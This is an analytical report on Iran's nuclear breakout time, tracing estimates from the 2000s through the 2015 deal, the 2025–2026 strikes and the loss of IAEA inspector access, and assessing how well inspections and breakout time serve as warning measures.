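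Iran installed centrifuges sooner than Albright expected. In November 2007 the IAEA reported nearly 3,000 in place at the main plant, more than a year before he thought Iran was likely to have the first 3,000 in operation. But he overestimated their output. For the secret plant he assumed 2.5 to 3 SWU a year from each machine, which he warned was at the high end. Iran's first-generation centrifuges have averaged about 0.8.

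By the end of 2011 Iran was running more than 6,000 centrifuges and had produced over three tonnes of LEU. It also had about 50 kg of uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Zarif (2012), an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, concluded that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon within a month of starting, but called this "highly unlikely". The one-month estimate assumed that Iran would use its entire main plant, that each centrifuge would maintain its usual output of about 0.9 SWU a year, and that 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium would be enough for a weapon. In the scenario that Zarif (2012) judged most likely, Iran would continue its announced programme and by June 2012 would be two and a half months from having enough for a weapon.

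Zarif also compared these results with those of four other analysts and research groups, using a starting date of 1 February 2012 for all of them. The scenarios that used the main halls at Natanz finished between 28 February and 12 July. Two of them seem to differ only in the number of machines. Breakout took 70 days with the 6,208 centrifuges that Iran was running and 54 days with all 8,000 that it had installed, which is the reduction one would expect from the extra machines.

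The one-month estimate also assumed that Iran could use its cascades as they were, a conclusion taken from Alexander Glaser's 2008 simulations. This was in doubt when Zarif published the estimate, because by late 2011 Glaser had reportedly said that the simulations left out certain effects and that Iran would more plausibly have to reconfigure the cascades first. Zarif's more cautious version of the same scenario took two and a half months, ending in mid-April.

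Albright's institute made similar estimates of two to four months in October 2012 and 1.0 to 1.6 months a year later. Over that year, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges and enriched more uranium to nearly 20%. The 2013 estimate is close to Zarif's one month, but the institute assumed a weapon would need 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, while Zarif assumed 15 kg. Iran had therefore come closer to a bomb between those two estimates, even though the breakout times were similar.

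### How the 2015 deal bought a year

The interim deal of November 2013 removed the most dangerous part of Iran's stock, the uranium enriched to 20%. In April 2014 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, told senators that Iran's breakout time was about two months. A year later the White House estimated it at two to three months, and said the deal then under negotiation would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

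Iran agreed to that deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, it accepted limits on the three things that mainly determine how long enrichment takes. The limits took effect in January 2016.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 9,000 | 5,060, all first-generation and all at Natanz | 10 years |
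| Stock of LEU | about 10 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | 5% | 3.67% | 15 years |

Iran also agreed to enrich no uranium at Fordow for 15 years, and it shipped most of its LEU to Russia in December 2015.

The limits on centrifuges and LEU together raised Iran's breakout time to a year, which no single limit would have done. The Wisconsin Project's estimates for 2015 show roughly how much each contributed. With 9,000 centrifuges and plenty of LEU, Iran would have needed 1.6 months. If the deal had cut the centrifuges to 5,060 but left the LEU in place, Iran would have needed just under three months. If it had removed the LEU but left all 9,000 centrifuges running, Iran would have had to start from natural uranium, which would have taken 6.8 months.

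The 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride that Iran could keep was too little to shorten breakout time much. It contained only about 203 kg of uranium, which at 3.67% enrichment included some 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. The cap on the enrichment level also prevented Iran from storing a lot of enrichment work in a small amount of material, as it had done with its 20% stock.

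The one-year estimate was fairly robust to its assumptions. The Wisconsin Project and Olli Heinonen used different figures for the enrichment work needed for a weapon and for each centrifuge's output, but both sets of figures give very close to twelve months with 5,060 centrifuges. Using the permitted low-enriched uranium would have shortened the time somewhat, and preparation and breakdowns would have lengthened it.

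Alan Kuperman calculated that the real breakout time under the deal would be about three months, hardly longer than before, because he found it laughable that Iran would leave its spare centrifuges in storage. The Brookings commentary made the stronger argument, since Iran had never installed centrifuges nearly as fast as his estimate required. But Kuperman was right that the official figure assumed Iran would keep to the deal's limit on centrifuges even while breaking the deal.

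The other weakness was that the limits expired. In April 2015 President Obama told the US broadcaster NPR that by the thirteenth to fifteenth year, when Iran would have more advanced centrifuges, breakout time might shrink almost to zero. Supporters of the deal therefore had to argue that keeping breakout time at a year for about a decade was worthwhile even if it later shrank to almost nothing.

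### From a year to a few days

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran stayed within the enrichment limits for about another year, then abandoned them in stages before they were due to expire. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe the limit on centrifuges.

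At first the breakout time fell only to a matter of months. Estimates in June 2020 ranged from three to six months. Iran then began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, and American officials gave steadily shorter estimates.

| Date | Who gave the estimate | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Antony Blinken, nominee for secretary of state | three or four months |
| April 2022 | Blinken, as secretary of state | a matter of weeks |
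| February 2023 | Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official | about 12 days |
| July 2024 | Blinken | one or two weeks |
| May 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | probably less than one week |

Kahl compared his estimate of 12 days with the 12 months Iran would have needed in 2018. Most of that drop had happened by 2022. Once Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for one weapon, adding to the stock could do little to speed up the first weapon, although it did increase the number that could follow. The stock grew from about 43 kg in May 2022 to more than 400 kg in June 2025, while the official estimate fell only from weeks to days.

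### Does uranium at 60% already count?

In June 2022 Albright's institute said Iran's breakout time was zero, while American officials still put it at weeks. Both used the same IAEA reports but were answering different questions.

The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU of any enrichment level. At 60%, about 42 kg of uranium contains that much. Iran's stock had just passed this amount, and the institute argued that Iran could now be sure of making an explosive device without further enrichment. It estimated that enriching to 90% would take a few more weeks. American officials included those weeks because they were measuring the time to weapons-grade uranium.

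The institute's estimate of zero was wrong by the definition of breakout time that most analysts use and this report follows, because Iran had no weapons-grade uranium in June 2022. A weapon made from 60% uranium would also be bulkier, and a government so close to 90% would have had little reason to settle for less. But the institute had identified a real problem with the measure, since estimates of the weeks needed to reach 90% did not show that Iran had crossed the IAEA's threshold for a weapon's worth of material.

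### Other reasons why the estimates differed

The assumed amount of uranium in a weapon has varied from 15 to 25 kg, even within one organisation. In 2006 Albright thought 15 to 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium was realistic, partly because Iraq had planned to use 15 kg in 1990. His institute's later estimates used 25 kg. The change lengthens an estimate by between a quarter and two-thirds, which adds several months if Iran starts from natural uranium but only a day or two if it starts from uranium enriched to 60%.

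Analysts also had to decide how much of the stock Iran could use. From 2012 Iran converted part of its 20% uranium to oxide for reactor fuel, which centrifuges cannot enrich. An analyst who excluded the oxide would estimate a longer breakout time than one who thought Iran could soon convert it back. The 2013 deal also relied on centrifuges being unable to enrich oxide when it allowed Iran to convert some of the 20% uranium instead of diluting it.

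Assumptions about preparation time mattered more as enrichment times fell to days. In Iran Watch's example, about 3,100 newer centrifuges could make enough uranium for one weapon in about three days, starting from a stock enriched to 60%. Shortly before the strikes of June 2025, Albright's institute estimated that Iran could produce its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium at Fordow in two to three days. Blinken's 2024 estimate of one or two weeks may have included time to prepare the plant, or allowed for centrifuges that produced less than expected, but it is hard to tell because officials seldom published their assumptions.

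The shortest estimates were probably calculated correctly, but they were less useful as forecasts because they left out delays that could easily have been longer than the enrichment itself. Still, the difference between three days and twelve might not have mattered much to a government planning a response, because either period could have ended before it agreed on what to do.

### The strikes of June 2025

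Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. According to a Reuters summary, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), in twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. This doesn't contradict their argument, because a country with enough centrifuges and enriched uranium can have a short breakout time without such a programme.

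The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. Under Iran Watch's less cautious assumptions, 167 kg of this uranium would supply five weapons, so the whole stock would be enough for thirteen. Iran would still have to enrich the uranium further and then build the weapons.

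Estimates of how far the strikes set Iran back varied from the start. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 that it was one to two years. These are estimates of how long Iran might need to recover what it had lost, not of its breakout time. They depend on whether Iran would try to rebuild the large plants or only enough capacity to finish enriching the 60% stock, which would be a far smaller job.

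On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war and killing Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, and other senior officials. *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that they struck several key nuclear sites a second time. After three months of fighting, the IAEA sent its members a report that made no major changes to its assessment of the nuclear programme (Reuters, *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change*, 2026). The agency had no inspectors at the sites to see what had happened, so the lack of major changes isn't evidence that the new strikes did little damage.

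In August 2026 President Trump claimed to have achieved "the essential denuclearization of Iran". PBS News' *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran’s ‘essential denuclearization’* (2026) disputed this because Iran probably still had material and machinery it could use for weapons. That month the Israeli news site ynet, in *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026), quoted unnamed experts who thought Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. It also reported that US intelligence believed Iran could still reach the large stock at Isfahan. The experts' estimate was for a complete bomb, so it is not comparable with the earlier estimates of days or weeks for the uranium alone.

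### What outsiders know in late 2026

By late November 2026, Iran had still not let IAEA inspectors back into the bombed facilities. It had occasionally let them into undamaged sites, including the Bushehr reactor in mid-September. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched material every month, but they had not checked Iran's for seventeen months.

The 440.9 kg figure is therefore an estimate for a single day, 13 June 2025. In its report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA acknowledges that it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Some of the stock may be buried or damaged, and Iran may have moved or further enriched some of it, although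 journalists often write that Iran "has" 440.9 kg.

Even less is known about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, seen by Reuters, the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. It was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had neither let it inspect the plant nor shown it the design. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the same tunnel network that Grossi thinks holds much of the 60% uranium, Iran's most dangerous material. No inspector has seen whether the plant is finished or has any working centrifuges.

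Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while President Trump is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was firmly committed to resuming its obligations once conditions allowed. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 9 September the agency's board voted to refer the matter to the UN Security Council, on the grounds that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any action by the council.

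The dispute was still unresolved at the board's next meeting. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), which gives the Iranian side, Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. The dispute leaves the IAEA unable to say how much uranium Iran has.

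No public evidence shows that Iran has used the gap to move towards a bomb, but the IAEA cannot rule out further enrichment or the diversion of material (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, Gulf News). On 15 November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judicial official, said that Iran might enrich to 90% for propulsion systems. His remark was not an official decision, but it suggests a civilian justification that Iran could give for making weapons-grade uranium.

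### Why nobody can give a firm estimate now

Every earlier estimate started from inspectors' counts, which were incomplete even then. Zarif noted in 2012 that all such estimates assumed that Iran had no secret plants, which was impossible to verify, and that the IAEA had full access to the declared ones, which was known to be false. But inspectors were still reporting the number of Iran's working centrifuges and the size of its enriched uranium stock every few months, and outsiders have had neither figure since June 2025.

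The estimate depends heavily on the missing information. In Iran Watch's example, breakout would take three days starting from 60% uranium, a month from LEU, or a little over three months from natural uranium. If Iran has no working plant, it would first have to build one, and the estimate would then depend mostly on how long that took. If the 60% uranium is under rubble, Iran would also need time to dig it out. Estimates can therefore range from a few days, under the assumptions most favourable to Iran, to a year or more under the least favourable. Public information does not show which end of that range is closer to the truth.

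A single official figure would therefore give a false impression of precision. It is more honest to give a range and state the assumptions behind each end. The short end deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest, because other governments would then have the least time to react. Iran would be a few days from having the material only if it had both a usable stock and a working plant, and nobody has confirmed that it has either.

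The 2026 negotiations covered Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its enrichment capacity, both of which the 2015 deal had limited. A memorandum that the United States and Iran negotiated in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In October the US vice-president, JD Vance, told Reuters that Iran must also make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity. In November Iran ruled out sending its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). That would not prevent it from diluting the uranium at home.

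Diluting the 60% uranium to LEU could greatly lengthen the breakout time. In Iran Watch's example, making weapons-grade uranium from LEU takes more than ten times as much work as making it from uranium at 60%. But the negotiators cannot calculate the gain until inspectors have found and measured the stock and counted the centrifuges that still work. Otherwise, some of the 60% uranium might go uncounted, and by Iran Watch's figures about 33 kg of it, less than a tenth of the stock, would be enough for a weapon.

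## Would inspectors notice in time?

Inspectors give useful warning of a breakout only if they notice it early enough for other governments to act. Before the state has its first weapon's worth of material, inspectors must detect a change, their agency must confirm what it means, governments must decide what to do, and their response must take effect. The test is whether all of this fits inside the breakout time:

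detection + confirmation + decision + response < breakout time

Warning time is the breakout time left after detection, so the other three stages have to fit into it. The durations in the following example are hypothetical.

| Stage | Length | Ends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors detect a change | 7 days | day 7 |
| The agency confirms what it means | 10 days | day 17 |
| Governments decide what to do | 21 days | day 38 |
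| The response takes effect | 14 days | day 52 |

If the breakout time were a year, as it was for Iran under the 2015 deal, the response would come about ten months before the state had enough material. If it were two months, the American estimate of April 2014, the response would come about a week before. If it were 12 days, the estimate of February 2023, the state would have enough material while the agency was still confirming what its inspectors had found.

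Better inspections can shorten only the first two stages, detection and confirmation. Even if both were instant, governments in this example would still need 35 days. They could save time by agreeing on a response in advance or by starting their discussions before the agency finished its work.

### What inspectors do at a declared plant

A state must give the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and report any relevant change before making it. Inspectors check the plant against this declaration when it is new and periodically until it closes permanently. At an enrichment plant, these checks allow them to recognise a cascade that the operator has connected differently from the declared design.

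Inspectors also audit the uranium by checking the operator's accounts against their own measurements and samples, and they take a full inventory once a year. Between visits, cameras record important areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container or interfered with equipment. Worldwide, the IAEA has more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and its inspectors checked about 27,900 seals in 2021.

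Inspectors check how far a plant has enriched its uranium by wiping surfaces and sending the samples to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of microscopic particles. The results take time to come back. An online enrichment monitor is faster because it measures the gas while the plant is running. The IAEA used one at Natanz under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

The IAEA normally announces a routine inspection a week ahead, or at least 24 hours ahead if the plant handles uranium enriched above 5%. It can make some of these inspections without notice. At centrifuge plants declared for 5% or less, inspectors can also enter the cascade halls at short notice, in practice two hours. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, these cascade hall visits should reveal in time whether a plant has made a significant quantity of uranium enriched above its declared level, while protecting sensitive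 details of the technology.

### How quickly the IAEA aims to detect a diversion

The IAEA decides how often to check nuclear material partly by how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The 2001 edition of its glossary sets a goal of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of HEU within one month if the HEU has not been in a reactor, and of LEU within one year. The agency may allow longer in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The 2022 edition still ties the frequency of inspections to such goals.

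These goals follow from the agency's estimates that making weapon parts takes one to three weeks from HEU compounds and three to twelve months from LEU. The LEU estimate includes the time needed to enrich it, so it is too long for a state with plenty of centrifuges and LEU. By 2013 Iran could have enriched its stock to weapons grade in one to two months, so a yearly check would have come far too late. The monthly goal for HEU is also too long when the HEU is already at 60%, since Iran's breakout time in 2023 was less than two weeks.

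Inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants much more often than these goals required. The goals are a minimum for planning inspections, and meeting them does not guarantee that inspectors would detect a breakout before it was complete.

### Why a large plant leaves less time

Iran's plants were small by commercial standards. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) compares a model plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year to a plant one-eighth the size. The larger plant could fuel about 30 large reactors and has at least 40 times the capacity Iran had just before the strikes of June 2025.

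By one estimate, turning LEU at 5% into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,200 SWU. Dividing this by each plant's capacity gives an idealised enrichment time, which excludes preparation.

| Plant | Capacity in SWU a year | Enrichment time for one weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's working centrifuges, 2015 | about 7,200 | about two months |
| Iran, just before the strikes of June 2025 | 60,000 to 100,000 | four to seven days |
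| Smaller commercial plant | 500,000 | about 21 hours |
| Large commercial plant | 4,000,000 | under three hours |

In the more realistic scenarios that Goldston and colleagues examined, the plants made weapons-grade uranium about half as fast as in the idealised calculation and got only about a sixth as much from the same LEU. Even so, they concluded that the operator could perhaps prepare the plant and produce the first significant quantity in only days.

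At this scale, nearly all of the breakout time is preparation. Inspectors who waited for signs of highly enriched uranium would have almost no warning time, so they would need to notice the preparations.

A large plant also has more LEU in stock. With a month's production stored, the large plant could make about 13 significant quantities in three days of enrichment, and the smaller one 1.7. This weakens the Arms Control Association's argument about Iran that a state would want several weapons, and that making material for them would give others more time to detect and block the attempt. The argument was sound for Iran in 2015, when making each weapon's worth from natural uranium would have taken months, but a large commercial plant could make that amount every few hours until its LEU ran out.

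### Faster detection

Goldston and colleagues proposed that the IAEA choose from a set of instruments that would watch a plant continuously, without an inspector present, to detect such a change quickly. Because plant operators do not want detailed data about their technology to leave the site, each instrument would send only a very short message, perhaps every six hours, to indicate whether it was working and whether a person needed to check something. If several independent instruments raised an alarm, the agency could send inspectors into the cascade halls at two hours' notice. There are few large plants, so it could station inspectors nearby.

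The instruments would need to give almost no false alarms. In its statistical checks of nuclear material, the IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5%. At a 5% rate, an instrument that reported every six hours would raise about 73 false alarms a year. Inspectors could not investigate them all, and a real alarm would be easy to dismiss.

Operators could benefit too, because the agency might let them ship LEU without waiting for an inspector to approve each cylinder. Less LEU would then build up on site, which would limit how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could make in a breakout.

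If inspectors found serious misuse or the operator refused to let them in, IAEA officials would first try to settle the matter with the state. The director general could then contact the state's foreign minister and, as a last resort, call a board meeting within a few hours. Goldston and colleagues considered this prospect a powerful deterrent.

Their proposal could cut the time needed for detection and confirmation to a few days or less, although in 2016 the agency was only beginning to deploy online enrichment monitors and most of the other instruments were still under development. It would shorten the later stages much less. Governments would learn of the problem at a board meeting, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

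### Fordow in early 2023

An undeclared change at Fordow shows how long detection and confirmation took in practice. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% there in November 2022, and the IAEA responded by inspecting the plant more often and more thoroughly.

On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors arrived without notice and found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way "substantially different" from its declaration. Iran then told the agency that it had made the change on 16 January, after an inspection earlier that day. The agency told Iran that its failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with its safeguards agreement.

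The next day, during a monthly check of the plant's nuclear material, inspectors took swipe samples near the point where the enriched uranium comes out. The laboratory found particles enriched to up to 83.7%, far above the declared 60% and not much below weapons grade.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Iran changes the connection, by its own account | 0 |
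| 21 January | Inspectors discover the change | 5 |
| 22 January | Inspectors take the swipe samples | 6 |
| 1 February | The IAEA reports the change to its board | 16 |
| 20 February | Iran offers an explanation for the particles | 35 |
| 26 February | Inspectors sample the plant's collected product | 41 |
| 30 March | The IAEA tells Iran it has no further questions for now | 73 |
| 6 June | Inspectors confirm that Iran has gone back to its earlier arrangement | 141 |

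According to the agency's report of 1 February, Iran corrected its declaration on 25 January, but later reports give the date as 25 February. Iran may have updated the declaration twice, since the 25 February version also contained new information about cascades it planned to install.

Iran attributed the particles to "unintended fluctuations" in enrichment, which it said might have happened when it started producing 60% enriched uranium in November 2022 or while it was replacing a feed cylinder. Inspectors could tell from the particles that some uranium had reached 83.7%, but not whether it was a trace or several kilograms.

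Inspectors therefore sampled the cylinder that had collected the plant's most highly enriched product since November. According to the IAEA, the uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60%. By mid-February, Fordow had produced only 19.2 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, which contains less than a third of a significant quantity.

In its letter of 30 March, the IAEA described the information from Iran as "not inconsistent" with the explanation. It had found no sign that Iran had collected any uranium enriched above 60% at Fordow, but said it could rule out diversion only after the annual inventory, which inspectors carried out in late April and early May. That September the IAEA (2023) told its board that it had accepted Iran's explanation and found no indication that Iran had diverted declared material.

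The Institute for Science and International Security (2023) was more sceptical, describing the fluctuations as something Iran "claimed". Outsiders had little evidence to judge by because the agency did not publish the operating data Iran had supplied. "Not inconsistent" means only that the evidence fitted an accident without proving one. However, the measurement of the cylinder matters more than the explanation for judging whether Iran was breaking out, because a breakout requires kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and inspectors found none.

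In February 2023 the IAEA said these events showed that it could detect and report changes at Iran's plants in good time. The claim was fair about detection, because inspectors found the change within five days, but they were already watching Fordow unusually closely.

Confirmation was much slower. If Iran's breakout time was about 12 days, as a Pentagon official estimated that February, a breakout that began on 16 January would have been complete by 28 January, before the IAEA had reported the change to its board and four weeks before inspectors sampled the product. Governments might have moved faster if inspectors had found clear evidence of a breakout, but detection in five days would still have left them only a week to respond.

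### What inspectors lose with access

Iran let inspectors keep visiting its enrichment plants after it stopped following the 2015 deal's monitoring rules in February 2021. But they could no longer visit Natanz and Fordow every day on request, and the agency's cameras recorded footage that Iran did not let it see. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed the equipment it had installed under the deal, including 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor at Natanz.

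Without the monitor, inspectors depended more on their visits and samples to notice a change in enrichment. Losing the cameras meant the agency knew less about Iran's centrifuges, because many of the cameras had recorded the workshops that made the parts. From February 2021 the agency also could not measure the total uranium stock precisely on any given day, and it relied on Iran's own estimates for a small part of it.

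Even if Iran had put the cameras back, the agency could not have filled the gap in its records. Inspectors call an unbroken record of what exists and where it is "continuity of knowledge". In May 2023 the IAEA said it could not restore that record for Iran's centrifuges and would have to start again from a new count. It also could not rule out that Iran had made far more centrifuges than inspectors had seen. If Iran had, breakout estimates based on the inspectors' counts would be too long.

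An inspectorate can also lose expertise. In September 2023 the IAEA complained that Iran had withdrawn its approval of experienced inspectors and denied visas to officials who worked on Iran. Equally qualified replacements would need time to learn a particular plant as well as their predecessors knew it.

A refusal of access is a warning sign. The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists it as a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that might result from a violation or that prevents the agency from ruling one out. But a refusal can have several causes, and Iran attributes its current refusal to the threat of further attacks. Governments then have to decide how to respond without knowing whether a breakout is under way, because Iran is keeping out the inspectors who could normally tell them.

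### Why detection may not bring a response

Governments have often been slow to intervene in Iran, even when they knew about a problem.

According to Wood and colleagues, the UN Security Council first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment in July 2006, almost four years after outsiders had revealed the programme, and Iran refused. This episode shows that governments may disagree about whether a violation calls for pressure or for more talks, and that a state can continue its programme in the meantime. It does not show how fast governments could act in an emergency, because Iran had suspended enrichment for part of that time and European governments were trying to negotiate a lasting settlement.

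A separate investigation made little progress even after the agency's board formally told Iran, in November 2022, to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. *IAEA Reports No Progress on Iran Probe* (Davenport, 2023) reports that ten months later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still waiting for a credible explanation for two of the sites. France, Germany, Britain and the United States accused Iran of a "deliberate refusal to engage earnestly" and threatened further action. The particles were evidence of past activity, so the matter was less urgent than a breakout would have been, but the case shows that governments may fail to get an explanation even after inspectors find evidence.

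The change at Fordow had a somewhat better outcome. Iran agreed to more frequent inspections, and by 6 June 2023 it had returned to its earlier way of running the cascades. From about the same time, it also cut its production of uranium enriched to 60% by roughly two-thirds. It is hard to know how much the agency's complaint contributed, since the production cut may have had more to do with Iran's relations with the United States.

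The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot make the council act, and a state with an ally among the permanent members may expect a veto. In October 2026 Grossi appealed for immediate access at a council meeting on Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but inspectors were still waiting for it a month later.

Governments can also act alone, without waiting for inspectors to detect a breakout, as Israel and the United States did in June 2025. When breakout time is only days, a government that relies on force to stop a breakout has a strong reason to attack before one starts, and may do so even if the other state has not decided to build a weapon.

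## How well does breakout time measure the danger?

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could probably make a weapon's worth of uranium in less than a week. That year's public US intelligence assessment said that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon", according to the Congressional Research Service. The two statements are compatible because breakout time measures only one part of the danger.

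### Why negotiators found it useful

Breakout time combines centrifuges, stockpile and enrichment level in one figure, so negotiators can trade them against each other. Without it, they would find it hard to judge whether a smaller stockpile would make up for another thousand centrifuges. *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique published by the US think tank FPRI, reports that before the 2015 deal Albright's institute calculated a breakout time of a year for Iran with 6,000 first-generation centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium. The final deal set limits of 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg, which also gave a year by the official estimate.

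Officials can also use breakout time to compare a proposed deal with no deal, or the same limits at different dates. The Brookings commentary called the measure "usefully quantitative" for this reason. When the United States later considered returning to the 2015 deal, State Department officials said the old limits would now give a breakout time of less than a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Comparing only the permitted number of centrifuges and kilograms of uranium would have shown no change. The measure was also unclassified, so legislators and outside analysts could debate it without secret intelligence.

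But two deals with the same breakout time may not be equally secure. FPRI points out that a cap on Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium works only while Iran keeps converting or shipping out what its plants produce. If Iran stops, its breakout time shrinks even though it has installed no new centrifuges. Under a cap on centrifuges, Iran would have to install more of them to shorten its breakout time, and inspectors are likely to see that. Negotiators therefore need to know which limits produce a deal's breakout time.

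### Capability and intent

A state's breakout time shortens when it adds centrifuges, whatever its reason for adding them. In the year to mid-2020, Iran's fell from about twelve months to between three and six. The Arms Control Association saw no sign that Iran had moved closer to deciding on a bomb, since Iran was announcing each step to the IAEA and could reverse them all. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) had likewise noted that Iran did not build a weapon during an earlier four-year period when its breakout time was under six months. The National Interest's *Breakout, Shmeakout* argues that the preoccupation with breakout is a basic mistake, because international agreements depend more on the parties' intentions and motives than on their capabilities.

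The usual defence of measuring capability is that outsiders can count centrifuges but not intentions, which may also change much faster. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a formal estimate by the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. It took this as evidence that Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits, but warned that even a decision to give up nuclear weapons would be "inherently reversible". If Iran's leaders do weigh costs, capability also affects intent, because a longer breakout time makes an attempt more likely to fail.

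The public reaction to that estimate shows the opposite danger, of paying too little attention to capability. The estimate's first sentence said that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program", and a footnote explained that the phrase did not cover declared enrichment. Most readers missed the footnote, according to Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013), a study published by the CIA. The sentence seemed to undercut the American campaign for sanctions, although that campaign mainly targeted the declared enrichment. Stephen Hadley, then the president's national security adviser, later suggested that such estimates should show how much each question matters. In his example, whether Iran was enriching uranium mattered more than whether it was working on a weapon.

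Iran's conduct from 2023 to 2025 supports the critics. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a journal article on the regional war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023, argues that Iran was "hedging", meaning it wanted to be able to build a bomb without building one. At first its leaders seemed to think this ability was restraining the United States. In April 2024, expecting an Israeli attack, Iranian officials began openly threatening to build weapons. Later that year, as Israel crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah, they toned down the threats and quietly advanced their work on weapon design instead of rushing to make the uranium for a bomb. The article relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with foreign officials, so its account of what Iran's leaders were thinking is plausible but uncertain.

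Breakout time was a poor guide to these changes. Early in 2024 Iran slightly reduced its stock of 60% uranium for the first time, probably as a conciliatory gesture, but its breakout time did not change. A more worrying sign came in mid-2024, when US intelligence dropped its long-standing statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. The official breakout estimate that July was one or two weeks, much the same as in early 2023.

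### Material and weapons

A second objection is that breakout time covers only making enough uranium for a weapon and leaves out the time needed to build the weapon. In June 2020 a leaked Israeli assessment put Iran six months from having the material but two years from a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. By early 2025 Iran could have made enough material for several bombs within a week, but building warheads would probably have taken up to six months, the Arms Control Association estimated in 2026. Calling such a country "a week from a bomb" greatly exaggerates how close it is, and may make a military strike seem more urgent than it is.

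Defenders of the measure reply that getting the material is the hardest part of building a weapon and so sets the pace. In 2007 the Carnegie Endowment said analysts generally assumed that a state could finish a weapon within six months of obtaining the material. It added that information about weapon design is exceedingly hard to get. Treverton's study likewise contrasts the slow accumulation of material with the "well-understood engineering chore" of designing the weapon.

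This reply was stronger in 2007 than in 2025. When Iran had few working centrifuges and little enriched uranium, enrichment was bound to take longer than any other step. Once it had a large stock enriched to 60%, the rest of the work on a weapon would probably have taken longer than the remaining enrichment, so estimates for the whole weapon became a better guide to when Iran could have one. Aaj News' *US intelligence* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, put the time needed for a weapon at up to a year in May 2026, unchanged since the previous summer. Breakout time was still a better guide to how long outsiders had to stop Iran while they knew where the uranium was.

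### Is one weapon the right unit?

A state that breaks out risks attack and may gain little from a single untested bomb. The Wisconsin Project pointed out in 2020 that testing the bomb would use up all the material. The state would then have revealed its intentions and have no weapon left to deter an attack. The Brookings commentary calls having one crude device the most precarious position for an aspiring nuclear power, because it makes the state a target before it can retaliate.

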